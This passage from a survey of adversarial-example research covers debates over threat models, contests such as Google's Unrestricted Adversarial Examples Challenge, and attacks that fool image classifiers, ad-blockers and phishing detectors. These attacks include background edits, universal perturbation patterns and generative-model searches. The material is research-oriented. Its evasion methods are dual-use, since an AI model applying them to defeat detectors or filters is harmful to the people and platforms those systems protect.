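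With r = 2% and m = 10,000, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and then repeats it, for a total error rate of 99.51%. Keeping the total to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000, and a longer attack would require an even lower rate.

Goodfellow disagreed with his former co-authors about the remedy. They had recommended reducing errors on ordinary data. He argued that no fixed classifier with any errors can withstand this attack for long, and that the model must keep changing while it is in use. His simplest illustration is a classifier that remembers every input and declines to answer when it sees one again. He did not offer this as a practical defence. An attacker could evade it by adding a little noise to each copy, and two honest people may well ask about the same e-mail, in which case the second would get no answer.

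The test set attack is realistic only where failed attempts have no serious consequences for the attacker. Goodfellow argued that an intruder who tries one pair of patterned glasses after another at a guarded door will probably be arrested. By contrast, someone trying to get a fake video past an automatic detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones it flags, and spread one that passes. It usually doesn't matter which fake gets through if many would damage the same politician. The attack is also much weaker when the attacker needs one particular wrong label. Goodfellow roughly estimated that the chance of success per try falls in proportion to the number of labels.

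### Backgrounds, lines and hot dogs

Gilmer and colleagues tested the best norm-trained defence against an attacker who only has to preserve an image's content. They used the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and none had succeeded.

For handwritten digits, preserving content means that a person can still read the digit. The first attack changed only the background. Gilmer and colleagues counted a pixel as foreground if it lay within two pixels, horizontally and vertically, of a bright pixel (value above 0.7). The attacker could alter all other pixels freely. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.

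The second attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the network still classified the digit correctly. It used no knowledge of the network or its training data and needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

Neither result is surprising, as they acknowledged, because the network had not been trained for such changes. The experiment also doesn't count as breaking the defence by the standards that Carlini and colleagues set out the following year, since Mądry and colleagues had claimed resistance only within their norm limit. But it shows that a larger limit wouldn't have helped, because the altered images were so far from the originals, in every norm, that a ball wide enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits.

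The phone app "Not Hotdog", which decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog, is a less formal example. It is reasonably accurate on ordinary pictures, but Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for its hashtag and found that users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These users presumably knew little about machine learning and had no access to the model. Some of them had in effect carried out the test set attack. Because people post their successes, the tweets can't be used to estimate how often the app fails, but they do show what untrained attackers try. A software engineer's review of the paper, *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), concluded that designers should plan first for "an army of internet trolls" and only later for a sophisticated adversary.

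### Goodfellow's disagreements

Most of the group held that a classifier that misclassifies a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed in a section of his own, arguing that the volume of errors seldom matters and that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared between models.

His example was the fast gradient sign method, which produces a single altered image for each original image and perturbation budget. Together, these altered images occupy zero volume in the space of possible inputs, yet most undefended classifiers misclassify them with very high probability. An attacker can exploit them easily because they can be computed with a formula.

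Gilmer's interest in volume drew on earlier work with an artificial data set of points on two high-dimensional spheres. He and others had proved that even a tiny error rate on this data set forces some errors to lie close to typical points. An attacker could reliably find these errors even when the classifier failed on fewer than one ordinary point in 100 million. If images behaved the same way, a classifier could resist small ℓ2 changes only by making fewer mistakes overall, but the 2018 paper noted that nobody had shown that they do. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) then reported evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a classifier's errors under small attacks and its errors on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same phenomenon.

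The two positions seem to fit different attackers. An attacker who draws random lines or tries random rotations has a chance of success that depends on how common errors are. One with access to the gradient can find rare errors if the gradient leads to them.

Goodfellow also thought the paper went too far in treating accuracy on ordinary images as the main consideration. He recommended estimating how often an attacker will be present. If attackers send a share p of all inputs, the overall error rate is

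(1 − p) × error on ordinary inputs + p × error on attacked inputs

and the designer should choose the classifier that makes this smallest. In an evaluation by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, a network trained with a variant of adversarial training beat an undefended one only if attackers sent at least 7.1% of inputs. A network trained with ordinary PGD was never the best choice of the three, at any value of p. The 7.1% comes from a ten-step attack inside a norm ball, and a stronger attack could move it.

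In his other dissent, in a footnote, he restates his view that small-norm work is useful basic research and adds that it may later have implications for the kinds of security discussed in the paper. His co-authors held a similar view. They suggested that the field present small-norm defences as contributions to machine learning and drop the security claims.

A few months later, Carlini and colleagues defended the norm-bounded threat model more fully. They called it "highly limited" and agreed that a network that resists small perturbations may not resist realistic attacks. But they thought a network that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers too, so the smaller problem is worth solving first. They also gave reasons unrelated to attackers, such as finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests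 have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

Their first point is partly right, since an attacker who can make any change can also make small ones. But it assumes that this attacker knows as much about the model as one limited to small changes, and a troll with a phone app does not. The objection about the test set attack also still holds, because a defence can protect against small perturbations while increasing the number of errors on unmodified images.

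### Ad-blockers as a counterexample

In November 2018, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues offered a counterexample to the claim that no real system fits the standard rules. In *AdVersarial*, they proposed ad-blockers, which they called a perfect example of one that does.

Most ad-blockers recognise advertisements by the code and addresses in a web page, and publishers evade them by changing the code. "Perceptual" ad-blockers look at the picture instead. For example, the company behind Adblock Plus was developing Sentinel, a neural network that finds advertisements in screenshots of Facebook pages. Tramèr and colleagues gave several reasons why the standard rules suit this case:

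- The ad-blocker runs on the user's own computer, so publishers can download it and study it. This makes the attack white-box.
- An advertising network has to show the advertisement it has at hand. It cannot try one after another until something gets through, which rules out the test set attack.
- Publishers want readers to see a normal page, so the change should not be noticeable.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual detection methods. Some examine one frame of a page at a time, and changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 or 4/255 always evaded the neural networks among them. Detectors that examine the whole page are harder to attack, because publishers and advertisers each control only part of the screenshot and don't know what the other will put there. For these, the researchers used 200 screenshots of news sites to compute a single pattern that a publisher could lay over any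 page at 99% transparency. It hid every advertisement from the detector in 20 test screenshots from other sites. They also showed that a social network user could post a perturbed picture that made the ad-blocker hide someone else's post. Sentinel was not public, so they trained a similar detector, but their attack also worked on Percival, an ad-blocking network that other researchers had built into a browser.

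This is the best case anyone made for the standard rules. It meets two of the conditions, since the attacker knows the model and can't choose the starting image. The condition on small changes fits less well, because an advertisement has to be attractive but needn't be indistinguishable from an earlier version. A new border or a different background would also work, which makes the attack content-preserving in Gilmer's terms. For example, one of the seven methods reduces a logo to a coarse pattern of light and dark, so it ignores small changes to pixels. Tramèr and colleagues defeated it by adding up to three transparent rows and columns to the logo, which a reader can't see on the page.

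For the same reason, training on norm-bounded perturbations would not protect the ad-blocker. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that it must also avoid hiding ordinary content by mistake. Small perturbations are convenient for the attacker here, but a defense prepared only for them would still fail.

The use of adversarial images against ad-blockers was also still a prediction. In 2018, publishers were evading ad-blockers by changing page code. Facebook kept rewriting the code that displays the word "Sponsored", which routinely fooled a popular ad-blocker. Tramèr and colleagues argued that ad-blockers could end that contest only by judging the page as it appears on screen, and that publishers would then turn to adversarial images. That is plausible, but it depends on ad-blockers making the change.

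### What real attackers did

Studies of images that criminals use mostly support Gilmer's side. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) examined pornographic pictures that advertise illicit services and are made to evade automatic filters. Slides by Yuan and colleagues contrast these pictures with those in the research literature, which are nearly indistinguishable from the originals. The criminals' attacks were content-constrained, since they used heavy noise, odd shapes, transparent boxes and changes of colour but kept the promotional message.

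In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate the websites of real companies to steal passwords. A commercial detector that relies on image classifiers had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in one month. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them and picked out the first 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, changed the style of the company's name, or left the name out, and none of these changes suggested that they had computed gradients.

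Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot rule it out without asking the attackers. Their sample also consists of pages the detector was unsure about, so it would miss any attack good enough to be confidently classified as harmless. Still, the simple methods evidently worked often enough to be worth using. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Gilmer's paper as perhaps the closest to their own, but criticize it for focusing on computer vision and covering only research from before 2018.

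Later work in other areas reached similar conclusions. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), based on evaluations of deployed systems, found it unclear how the usual threat model applies to vision systems in use, and noted that attackers have other methods. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to escape detection. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), however, describes a possible realistic threat from small perturbations, in which altered photographs made commercial models that answer questions about images name the wrong public figure.

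### The proposed remedies

Gilmer and colleagues wanted security papers to begin with a real system and the attacks that people already make on it. They held up a study by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley as a good example. Sculley and colleagues noticed that spammers were misspelling the kinds of words that spam filters looked for, and built a filter that could handle misspellings. The filter addressed something spammers were doing at the time, though it did not stop all spam.

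Starting from a real system also changes the assumptions about the attacker. A social network might ban a user after a single pornographic upload, so its defence may not need to withstand an attacker who knows all its parameters and can query it endlessly. The network can also let users report whatever the classifier misses.

Some of the best protection may lie outside the classifier. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command. The iPhone's face unlock uses a depth map as well as a picture, which makes a printed photograph much less useful to a thief. Apruzzese and colleagues later described a layered system at Facebook, where the classifier that inspects a post for spam or nudity is the last of four layers. The earlier layers look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. The first layer blocks rapid repeated queries, which the test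 set attack and most black-box attacks depend on. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible.

Gilmer and colleagues proposed held-out transformations to measure the classifier itself. Researchers would collect families of changes that people agree leave the content intact, such as rotations, added lines and altered backgrounds, then keep some families out of training and test the classifier on those. This imitates an attacker who uses a change the designers did not anticipate.

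Part of the appeal of measuring accuracy on a fixed collection of altered images is that the results would be more trustworthy, because the test needs no search for the worst perturbation. Robustness scores inside a norm ball depend on an approximate search, so a defence can look strong only because the attack was weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown how common this was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), where they got round seven of nine defences accepted at a single conference. Together with two earlier papers, this brought the number of discredited defences to 18. Gilmer and colleagues suggested a simple check for the problem. If a defence scores better against an attacker with more freedom than against one with less, the test is incomplete, because the freer attacker could always copy the other.

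Testing on random changes is a weaker test because they usually do less damage than changes crafted against a particular model, so a classifier that passes may still fail against a determined attacker. Gilmer and colleagues presented the test as a necessary step, not a guarantee. Mu and Gilmer (2019) built a related test, *MNIST-C*, from 15 kinds of corruption that leave MNIST digits readable, and found that several published defences made networks markedly worse on it. Other researchers later tested defences on entire types of attack that they had excluded from training.

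All these proposals need a way to decide whether an altered image still has the same content. The best automatic measures of image similarity were neural networks, and so were open to the same attacks. One reader of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues argued in notes that defining which changes preserve content requires knowing which images people treat as equivalent for the task, which may be as hard as building a perfect classifier. The organisers of a contest announced two months later, including Goodfellow, left the decision to human judges.

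## Contests with no limit on the attacker (2018 to 2021)

Google announced the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge on 13 September 2018. Entrants could build a classifier or try to fool one. Brown and Olsson (2018) wrote in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that attackers could submit "absolutely any image of a bird or a bicycle". The image could be a photograph, a 3D render, a composite made in an image editor or the output of a generative model. Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson organised the contest with Nicholas Carlini, Chiyuan Zhang and Ian Goodfellow, also of Google, and Paul Christiano of OpenAI. They planned a large prize for the first classifier to go 90 days without a confident mistake.

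Google Brain had run a more conventional contest the year before, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Attackers could not query the target models, so they had to make images that would fool as many models as possible.

### Birds, bicycles and human judges

Brown and colleagues wanted a question that people could answer reliably for any image and that existing networks could answer perfectly for ordinary photographs. Telling birds from bicycles met both conditions. They also avoided tasks that a hand-written program could solve, such as reversing a string of letters. They expected that if they set such a task and required entrants to use machine learning, the best entries would barely meet whatever definition of machine learning they adopted.

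An attack image need not resemble any labelled photograph, so people have to label it. The organisers planned to show each image to at least three reviewers. It would count only if every reviewer was certain that it contained a bird or a bicycle but not both, and was confident that no other reviewer would disagree. The object had to fill at least half the picture, with no part cut off or hidden. It also had to be real, although a photorealistic rendering was acceptable.

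These conditions narrow "absolutely any image" considerably. Most people can recognise a toy bird, a cartoon bicycle or a bicycle behind a fence, but none of these would be a valid attack. Brown and Olsson chose the conditions to make the defenders' task as easy as possible, so that a failure could not be blamed on the task's difficulty.

### What each rule prevents

A classifier in this contest may answer "bird" or "bicycle", or it may abstain. Because it can abstain, a defence doesn't have to recognise every strange picture, but it must avoid being confidently wrong. Brown and colleagues gave the example of a home assistant that interprets speech as a request to text a private message to someone. If it is unsure of the name, it can ask, but if it confidently picks the wrong one, it sends the message to a stranger.

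To stop entrants from submitting a model that always abstains, the rules required each model to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle images, and to get all of those answers right.

The contest was fully white-box, meaning attackers would receive the source code, training code and trained parameters. A defence could not survive just because its mistakes were hard to find from outside. The code also had to be readable and process at least one image a minute on a standard graphics processor, which stopped entrants from making attacks impractically slow.

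A single confident mistake would break a defence, because an attacker could keep repeating it, as in the test set attack. The organisers would publish the attack images every week, and each new defence had to withstand all the images published before it, which kept entrants from resubmitting a broken model without fixing it.

The 90 days gave outsiders time to study a defence, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had studied the published defences they bypassed. The contest had no closing date, so a defence could not win merely by outperforming the other entries.

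Half of the prize money was for defenders and half for attackers. A review board would choose promising defences and offer a small reward for breaking each one, so that the organisers didn't pay people to break weak entries. A team whose defence wasn't chosen could put up the reward itself and would get it back if the defence survived. AI companies later offered similar rewards for getting past the safeguards of language models.

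Each team could upload only ten attack images a day, because people had to check every one. But attackers had the model on their own computers, so they could try millions of images privately and upload only the ones that worked.

### Could a defender win by abstaining on everything unusual?

The rules allowed a model to abstain on every adversarial input, so a defender might try to build one that answered only when a picture looked completely ordinary. The eligibility images were private, so the model could not simply memorise them, but an entrant might learn something about them by submitting many versions of a model. The organisers therefore reserved the right to run further tests, and cited a 2015 case in which a team from the Chinese company Baidu was barred from another competition.

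The model would therefore have to recognise ordinary pictures it had never seen, and decline to label all others. But a detector of unusual pictures is itself a classifier, so an attacker with full access can search for a picture that the detector accepts and the rest of the model mislabels.

A model can also fail on ordinary photographs. One that classifies 1,000 of them without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.3% (the 95% confidence limit). At that rate, the test set attack would succeed after about 330 photographs on average. To last 90 days, the model would need an error rate far lower than a test of that size could confirm.

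The objection is more convincing as a criticism of what the prize would reward, because a model could win while abstaining on a fifth of ordinary pictures and on every tilted or oddly coloured one. That may be acceptable in a home assistant, which can ask again, but such a model would be much less useful in a self-driving car, which must respond to the object ahead even when its classifier abstains.

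### How small is the norm ball?

In an appendix, Brown and colleagues estimated how few of all possible images the usual ℓ∞ attacks can reach. They considered images 229 pixels wide and 229 high, or 52,441 pixels, with 256 possible values for each pixel. This gives 256⁵²⁴⁴¹ possible images. An attacker who may move each value up or down by 16 has about 32 choices per pixel, so the ball around one photograph contains about 32⁵²⁴⁴¹ images. They multiplied this by the 40,152 test images of the 2014 ImageNet challenge and ignored any overlap between the balls:

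40,152 × 32⁵²⁴⁴¹ / 256⁵²⁴⁴¹ = 40,152 × (1/8)⁵²⁴⁴¹ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷³⁵⁴

The paper gives the result as 10⁻⁴⁴⁹⁴, which is an arithmetic error. The formula also uses one number per pixel, as in a greyscale picture. With three numbers per pixel, the share would be about 10⁻¹⁴²⁰⁷².

The share is tiny on any of these figures, but this proves little about security, because almost every possible image looks like television static and the contest's reviewers would reject it. The share should be compared with the images that people would agree show a bird or a bicycle, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

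The number of images available to an attacker is a poor guide to how dangerous the attack is. The grid of rotations and shifts described earlier produces only 775 versions of each photograph, or about 31 million for all 40,152. The ball around a single photograph contains more than 10⁷⁸⁹³¹ images. Yet images from the grid often fooled networks trained to withstand attacks inside the ball, which fits Goodfellow's view that the volume of errors seldom matters.

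### The warm-up

Before offering prizes, the organisers wanted evidence that someone could solve the task against fixed attacks. They chose three:

- The spatial attack tries a grid of rotations and shifts, as Engstrom and colleagues had done.
- SPSA makes small random changes to an image, compares the model's outputs, and uses the differences to estimate the gradient. It keeps its changes inside an ℓ∞ ball.
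- The boundary attack sees only the model's final answer. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original photograph, staying just on the wrong side of the boundary between the two answers.

The project page's scoreboard gives each model's percentage accuracy at 80% coverage. The organisers later added a test on common corruptions, such as noise and blur.

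| Model | Date | Ordinary images | Corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on bird and bicycle pictures | Oct 2018 | 98.8 | 74.6 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | Sept 2018 | 100 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li) | Jan 2019 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato) | Dec 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

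The two ResNets, a standard network design, were Google's own baselines. The one trained on ImageNet scored 92.2% against rotations and shifts without any special defence, nearly three times the accuracy of Engstrom's ImageNet network under a similar attack. The easier task probably explains much of the gap. A network may classify a tilted sparrow as another bird, which is an error when there are 1,000 categories but not when the task is only to tell birds from bicycles.

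Small perturbations still defeated the same network almost completely. The hard part of the warm-up was therefore defending against norm-bounded attacks, even though the contest was meant to take the field beyond them, and the entries that succeeded came from research on such attacks. TRADESv2 built on TRADES, the form of adversarial training mentioned earlier. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, also describes a version for the bird-or-bicycle task that is designed to be unaffected by spatial changes. The name of Qin and Uesato's entry refers to local linearity regularisation. This method penalises a network during training when its loss near a training image departs from a straight line, which makes the network less likely to withstand gradient-based attacks only because its loss is jagged.

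### A trivial defence

Perfect scores on fixed attacks are weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues showed this with a deliberately useless defence that stops two of the three fixed attacks. It needs no new training, only a few lines of code around an existing network. The code adds a little random noise to each image before passing it to the network, then replaces the network's probabilities with 1 for the more probable label and 0 for the other.

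The noise defeats the boundary attack because it moves the boundary slightly with each query, so the attack can't follow it. The rounding defeats SPSA because a small change to the image usually leaves the output at exactly 1 and 0, which removes the differences SPSA relies on. The underlying network is as easy to fool as before, and an attacker with full access could remove the extra code. The trick doesn't work on the spatial attack, which tries every setting on the grid and needs no gradient.

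TRADESv2 and Qin and Uesato's entry were serious training methods, and nothing suggests that they used such a trick. But no one could have distinguished a serious method from a trick by the warm-up scores alone. The organisers expected this and meant the open contest to show the difference.

### Did the prize phase ever run?

The project page *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) said from the start that the contest would begin once someone had conclusively beaten the warm-up attacks. According to a BBC report republished by Citi Newsroom, Google had not yet decided the size of the prize fund. The report also put the 90-day award at a quarter of the fund, while the paper put it at half.

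Qin and Uesato's perfect scores came 15 months after the announcement. The organisers then wrote on the project page that they were verifying the entry with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. A copy of the page from November 2025 still has that notice. The code repository that Brown and colleagues set up is now under the account of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and was last changed on 17 September 2020.

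The prize phase almost certainly never ran, so nobody knows how long the two best entries would have lasted against attackers who could submit whatever they liked. There is no known announcement of a launch, a final prize sum, an attack on a staked defence, a winner, the result of the verification or a cancellation. The reason the phase did not run is not on record.

### A contest for the smallest perturbation

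The Adversarial Vision Challenge was already under way when Google made its announcement, and it did finish. Researchers at the University of Tübingen ran it with colleagues at Google Brain and elsewhere, and accepted entries from July to November 2018. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules, and a chapter of the same name (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

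In AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*, the official contest page, the attacker's task is to find "the smallest possible image perturbations" that make a model err. The size of a change was measured in ℓ2 distance. The photographs were 64 pixels wide and high and came from 200 categories. Attackers could send the model up to 1,000 images for each photograph and saw only its answers. To score a defence, the organisers took the smallest successful change that any of the five best attacks had found for each photograph, then the median over all photographs. A higher median meant a better defence.

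A rotation or a change of hue would have been nearly useless under this scoring, because both usually produce a large ℓ2 distance. The other rules also differed from Google's. The organisers counted a failure to classify a valid image as an error, so a defence could not abstain. Models had to give the same answer to the same image every time, which ruled out the random noise in the trivial defence. They also could not retain information about earlier images, so Goodfellow's idea of a classifier that declines repeated inputs would have been against the rules.

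The contest drew 352 participants to the defence track, 96 to the main attack track and 63 to a track in which attackers had to produce a particular wrong label. Together they made well over 3,000 submissions. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Petuum won the defence track with three networks trained by TRADES, beating the second-placed team by 11.41% in mean perturbation distance, according to Zhang and colleagues. Two months after winning this contest for small perturbations, TRADES nearly solved the warm-up for the unrestricted one.

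Brendel and colleagues retested the winning defences with white-box attacks, and the improvement carried over only slightly. For some photographs, the smallest changes that fooled them were clearly visible but would not mislead a person. When attackers needed a particular wrong label, the changes were larger and contained features of the target class, such as dog faces or parts of a pizza.

### The ImageNet competition of 2021

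A contest with "unrestricted" in its name did reach a result in 2021. Alibaba, Tsinghua University and others organised it, and Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) reported it in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*. About a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions. The contest used "unrestricted" in the looser sense, because every attack had to start from a given ImageNet photograph. There was no defence track, and the teams attacked fixed networks that the organisers had chosen.

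In the first two stages, a computer calculated the score:

100 × success rate × naturalness × similarity

The success rate was the share of images that fooled the networks. The organisers measured naturalness with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of the altered images' neural-network features with those of the originals. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the network features of each altered image with those of its own original. An LPIPS distance of up to 0.2 carried no penalty, a distance of 0.45 reduced a team's score by about 29%, and a distance of 0.7 reduced it to zero. Chen and colleagues added the similarity measure to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures that were already known to fool networks.

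In the final stage, each team submitted its program, and the organisers ran it on 5,000 photographs that the teams had not seen. Five people compared each successful attack image with its original and decided by majority whether it still showed the same thing. If it did not, it scored zero. Five people also rated the image's quality on a five-level scale, and it earned its average rating divided by five, so the maximum total was 5,000 points. The paper lists the levels from best (1) to worst (5), but higher numbers earn more points under the formula, so the organisers must have reversed the scale when they scored.

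| Team | Attack | Success in second stage (%) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | ℓ∞ perturbation with the smallest budget that seemed to work | 82.8 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | Changes to the strength of fine and coarse detail | 76.0 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | Perturbation with a penalty for visible difference | 76.6 | 1,861 |
| Advers | ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 32/255 | 80.0 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 16/255 | 80.0 | 1,805 |

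The winning attack, by the team AdvRandom, was norm-bounded. The team, which included Hongyang Zhang of TRADES, did not know which networks it would have to fool, so it used eight others to craft each perturbation and eight more to check it. It began with a limit of 4/255 and raised it in steps, up to 64/255 if necessary, until the checking networks gave the true label a probability below 1%. It therefore made heavy changes only to photographs on which fainter ones had failed.

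GoodAdv came second with a method that had no norm limit. It split each photograph into fine and coarse detail with a Fourier transform and concentrated its changes in the fine detail, to which the human eye is less sensitive. The scores suggest that it placed second because its attacks succeeded so often, although Chen and colleagues credit the good visual quality of its images. AdvRandom's average quality was 2.85 out of 5, and AdvRandom reported that the next best figure was 2.3. To reach 2,114 points with a quality of 2.3 or less, GoodAdv must have succeeded on about 92% of the final photographs or more, compared with about 78% for AdvRandom. Advers succeeded on 95.5% but finished fourth because its average quality was only about 1.9.

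None of the five best teams used rotation, recolouring or invented pictures as its attack. fangzheng00 rotated images only while calculating gradients, so that its perturbations would fool more networks. The teams had little reason to use such attacks, because LPIPS penalised distance from the original and the judges' top quality level was reserved for images that remained basically consistent with it. An obviously recoloured bird could lose points on both counts even if everyone recognised it. Advers tried many kinds of attack in the first stage and settled on ℓ∞ perturbations because they earned a higher machine score.

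## Attack images made or edited by generative models (2017 to 2025)

An attacker who rotates an image or shifts its hue has two or three numbers to adjust. With a generative model, the attacker can adjust dozens or more, and most settings produce a picture that looks roughly like a real digit, face or building. From 2017, researchers used such models to attack classifiers, first by altering existing images and soon by generating new ones.

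### From a list of numbers to an image

A generative model is a neural network that learns from example images to produce new ones of the same kind. Most of the early attacks used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones, and the generator adjusts its parameters to make that harder. If training goes well, almost any code drawn at random gives a plausible image, and a small change to the code makes a small, meaningful change to the picture, such as a thicker stroke in a digit. Random pixel values, by contrast, almost always look like static. An attacker who searches over codes therefore considers only images that the generator can make, most of which look realistic. With full access to the classifier,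 the attacker can also compute how its loss changes with the code and use that gradient to guide the search. However, the generator limits the quality of the images, and codes unlike those used in training can still give unrecognisable pictures.

### Searching around an existing image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, started from a given image x. They trained a GAN and a third network, the inverter I, which estimates the code that would reproduce an image. Their attack looks for the closest code to I(x) whose image gets a different label:

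x* = G(z*), where z* minimises ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

Here G is the generator and f is the classifier. The search draws 5,000 random codes very close to I(x), sends the resulting images to the classifier, and widens the range slightly if every label stays the same. It needs only the classifier's predicted labels, so it also works on classifiers without gradients, such as random forests. A version that starts with a wide range and narrows it was about four times as fast.

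On MNIST, the images that fooled a random forest with 90.5% accuracy were an average distance of 1.24 from the originals in code space. For LeNet, a small convolutional network with 98.7% accuracy, the average was 1.61. Among 80 other classifiers, the more accurate ones also had larger average distances. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed using this distance to compare classifiers without labelled data.

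However, this search does not hold the true class fixed. The generator learned from unlabelled images, and moving far enough through its codes can turn one legible digit into another. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their larger changes had this effect. For example, to make a classifier of churches and towers answer "tower" for a picture of a church, their attack sometimes turned a tree into a tower, in which case the classifier may have been right. In a pilot study with 20 digits, people judged that 88% of the images made against the random forest and 71% of those made against LeNet looked handwritten, but Zhao and colleagues did not ask them which digit they saw.

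### Inventing an image of a chosen class

In May 2018, Song and colleagues addressed this problem with a generator that takes a label as well as a code, z. Given the label "7", it produces an image of a 7. They trained it alongside an auxiliary classifier, c, which learns to classify both real and generated images. The attack needs no original image.

Suppose the attacker wants a picture that people see as y_source and the target classifier f labels y_target. The attack adjusts z to minimise

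L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and the three terms are

- L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)), which falls as the target classifier grows more confident in the wrong label;
- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), which lets each of the m numbers in the code move freely up to ε from a random starting code z⁰ and penalises any further movement;
- L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)), which falls as the auxiliary classifier grows more confident in the intended label.

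Without L₁, every search for a given class might end at the same picture. L₂ uses the auxiliary classifier in place of a human judge. This helps only if it and the target classifier make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed they mostly would.

A variant adds a small perturbation to the generated image, with a limit on the change to each pixel, and optimises the perturbation and the code together. The usual norm-bounded attack is a special case in which a lookup of test-set images replaces the generator.

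The generated images had no human labels, so Song and colleagues paid online workers to label them. Five workers saw each image and chose a class, or "N/A" if it looked illegitimate or belonged to no class, and the majority answer became the label. In a trial on real MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time. To keep the labelling easy, the experiments used only digits and faces, and the classifier sorted the faces into male and female.

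The first targets were two certified defences for MNIST. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a known share of images, no change within a norm limit can alter the classifier's answer. With ε = 0.1, the proofs guaranteed that norm-bounded attacks could succeed on at most 35.0% of digits against one defence and 5.8% against the other. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit against each defence and reported success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%. Every image fooled the defence by construction, so these rates are the share that people read as the intended digit. The rates were lowest for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%. Song and colleagues note that the proofs remain valid because they never covered such images.

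The second set of targets consisted of adversarially trained networks, and this time the attacker had to make the network output a particular wrong label. The table gives percentages.

| Data | Accuracy on ordinary images | PGD success | Success of generated images | Success with added perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.4 | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SVHN house numbers | 96.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
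| CelebA faces | 97.3 | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

The PGD column is not directly comparable because PGD has to alter a photograph that someone else chose, while this attacker can choose a starting point where the network is weak. The attacker loses that advantage if it must use a given image.

The errors were also mostly specific to one network. Song and colleagues tested other networks on the digits that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' network and whose labels people had confirmed. A network of the same design with ordinary training labelled 95.1% of them correctly. Adding perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel lowered this to 78.3%. Without them, the generated digits would make a weak black-box attack.

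Song and colleagues also paired each attack image with a real one and asked workers which was synthetic. The workers were right 76.8% and 78.2% of the time for images made against the certified defences, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 92.9% and 87.6% of the time for PGD images with perturbations large enough to succeed about as often.

### New colours and textures for real photographs

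GANs of the time were hard to train on datasets as varied as ImageNet, so this method was limited to simple images. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Anand Bhattad and colleagues instead used existing networks to edit real photographs.

The colour attack uses a colourisation network, which fills in plausible colours for a greyscale photograph based on a few hints, such as "this spot is red". The attacker follows the gradient to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier gives the chosen wrong label. An umbrella can plausibly be almost any colour, but a road cannot. The attack therefore divides the picture into eight regions by colour, finds those where the network's colour predictions are most certain, and supplies the true colours there as hints. In the texture attack, the attacker finds a similar-looking photograph from the target class and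 shifts the original's texture towards it.

Both attacks produced the chosen label at least about 98% of the time on three standard ImageNet networks. Bhattad and colleagues also tested Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-and-saturation attack on the same task, and it succeeded 1.2% of the time. They then ran a version of the colour attack that altered the colourisation network itself. The resulting images looked unnatural but showed which colours the classifier associates with a class. Targeting "golf cart" tinted the whole picture green, and targeting "tench", a fish, turned a grey road blue.

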